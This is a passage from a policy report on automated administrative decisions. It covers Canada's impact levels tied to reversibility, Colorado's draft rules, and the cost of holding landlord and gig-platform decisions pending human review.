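Canada's federal government ties the safeguards to how hard a decision is to undo. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that federal departments use for administrative decisions, including software with fixed rules. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment assigns the levels below, which come from the version in force in April 2024.

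| Level | Usual effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

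Of these rules, this scale comes closest to using reversibility to decide whether human review happens before or after a decision takes effect. A decision that is hard to reverse has to wait for a human, while an easily reversible one can take effect at once. At the higher levels, people who are denied a benefit or service get an explanation with the decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive doesn't set a common deadline for the answer or suspend the decision during a challenge.

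The scale combines duration with reversibility, and the two don't always match. Sending someone's medical file to a stranger takes a second but is irreversible, while a wrong entry in a database might last for years and still be easy to correct. A department would have to decide which matters more, and for review windows reversibility usually does.

The rating also depends on what the department counts as an effect. A debt notice could be rated level II because the government can refund the money. The government could also refund Robodebt payments, but many people had paid or worried about the debts for years. A department that rated only the payment would let software issue the notices on its own.

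Departments set the level for a whole system before it starts operating. A four-week delay in a payment may affect someone with savings only briefly but cause lasting harm to someone about to lose their home. A level based on the typical case doesn't distinguish between them, so the system would need another way to identify urgent cases, such as a question on the appeal form.

### When a hold is worth its cost

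Businesses object to strict review duties mainly because of the cost and the short time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or a staged start. He also argued that simple cutoff rules shouldn't count as automated decision-making technology. If Colorado agreed, a product like CrimSAFE, which matches applicants against criteria chosen by the landlord, might fall outside the act. The privacy organization EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at about the same time.

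Acting before review is easiest to justify when delay is dangerous or expensive and errors are rare. A platform that receives a credible report of drunk driving shouldn't leave the driver on the road for two weeks while it investigates. Postponing only the decisions that people challenge is less burdensome than postponing all of them, but it gives people with weak cases a reason to challenge, because they gain time even if they lose.

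The cost of a hold also depends on how long the review takes. In a hypothetical example, an apartment rents for $1,800 a month, or $60 a day, the landlord could find a tenant immediately, and one challenge in ten succeeds.

| Length of the hold | Cost per challenge | Cost per corrected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $180 | $1,800 |
| 45 days | $2,700 | $27,000 |

Few landlords would accept the longer hold, and the cost might reach other tenants through higher rents. A three-day hold seems much more reasonable, since a family that wrongly loses an apartment may easily spend $1,800 on temporary housing and new applications. So a law requiring landlords to hold apartments would also have to make reviews very quick. For a lease renewal, even a 45-day hold may cost the landlord little because the tenant is still paying rent.

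How a platform can protect a driver's income during the review depends on why it suspended him. In a dispute about low ratings, it can let him keep working at little cost. In a dispute about safety, it could suspend him but keep paying him, just as aid pending appeal continues a benefit. For ten two-week suspensions at €600 a week, paying every driver would cost €12,000. If one of the suspensions was wrong, paying only that driver after he wins would cost €1,200, but he would have to get through the two weeks without the money. The EU directive leaves this choice to national law and the platforms.

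The argument that errors are rare needs evidence from the particular system. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 93 percent of its automatic fraud findings, which it presumably didn't expect. Colorado's August draft would make companies record whether each reviewer approved, changed or overrode the decision, but it wouldn't require them to publish the results. The results would cover only people who asked for a review, so, like the Medicare reversal rates, they wouldn't show the overall error rate.
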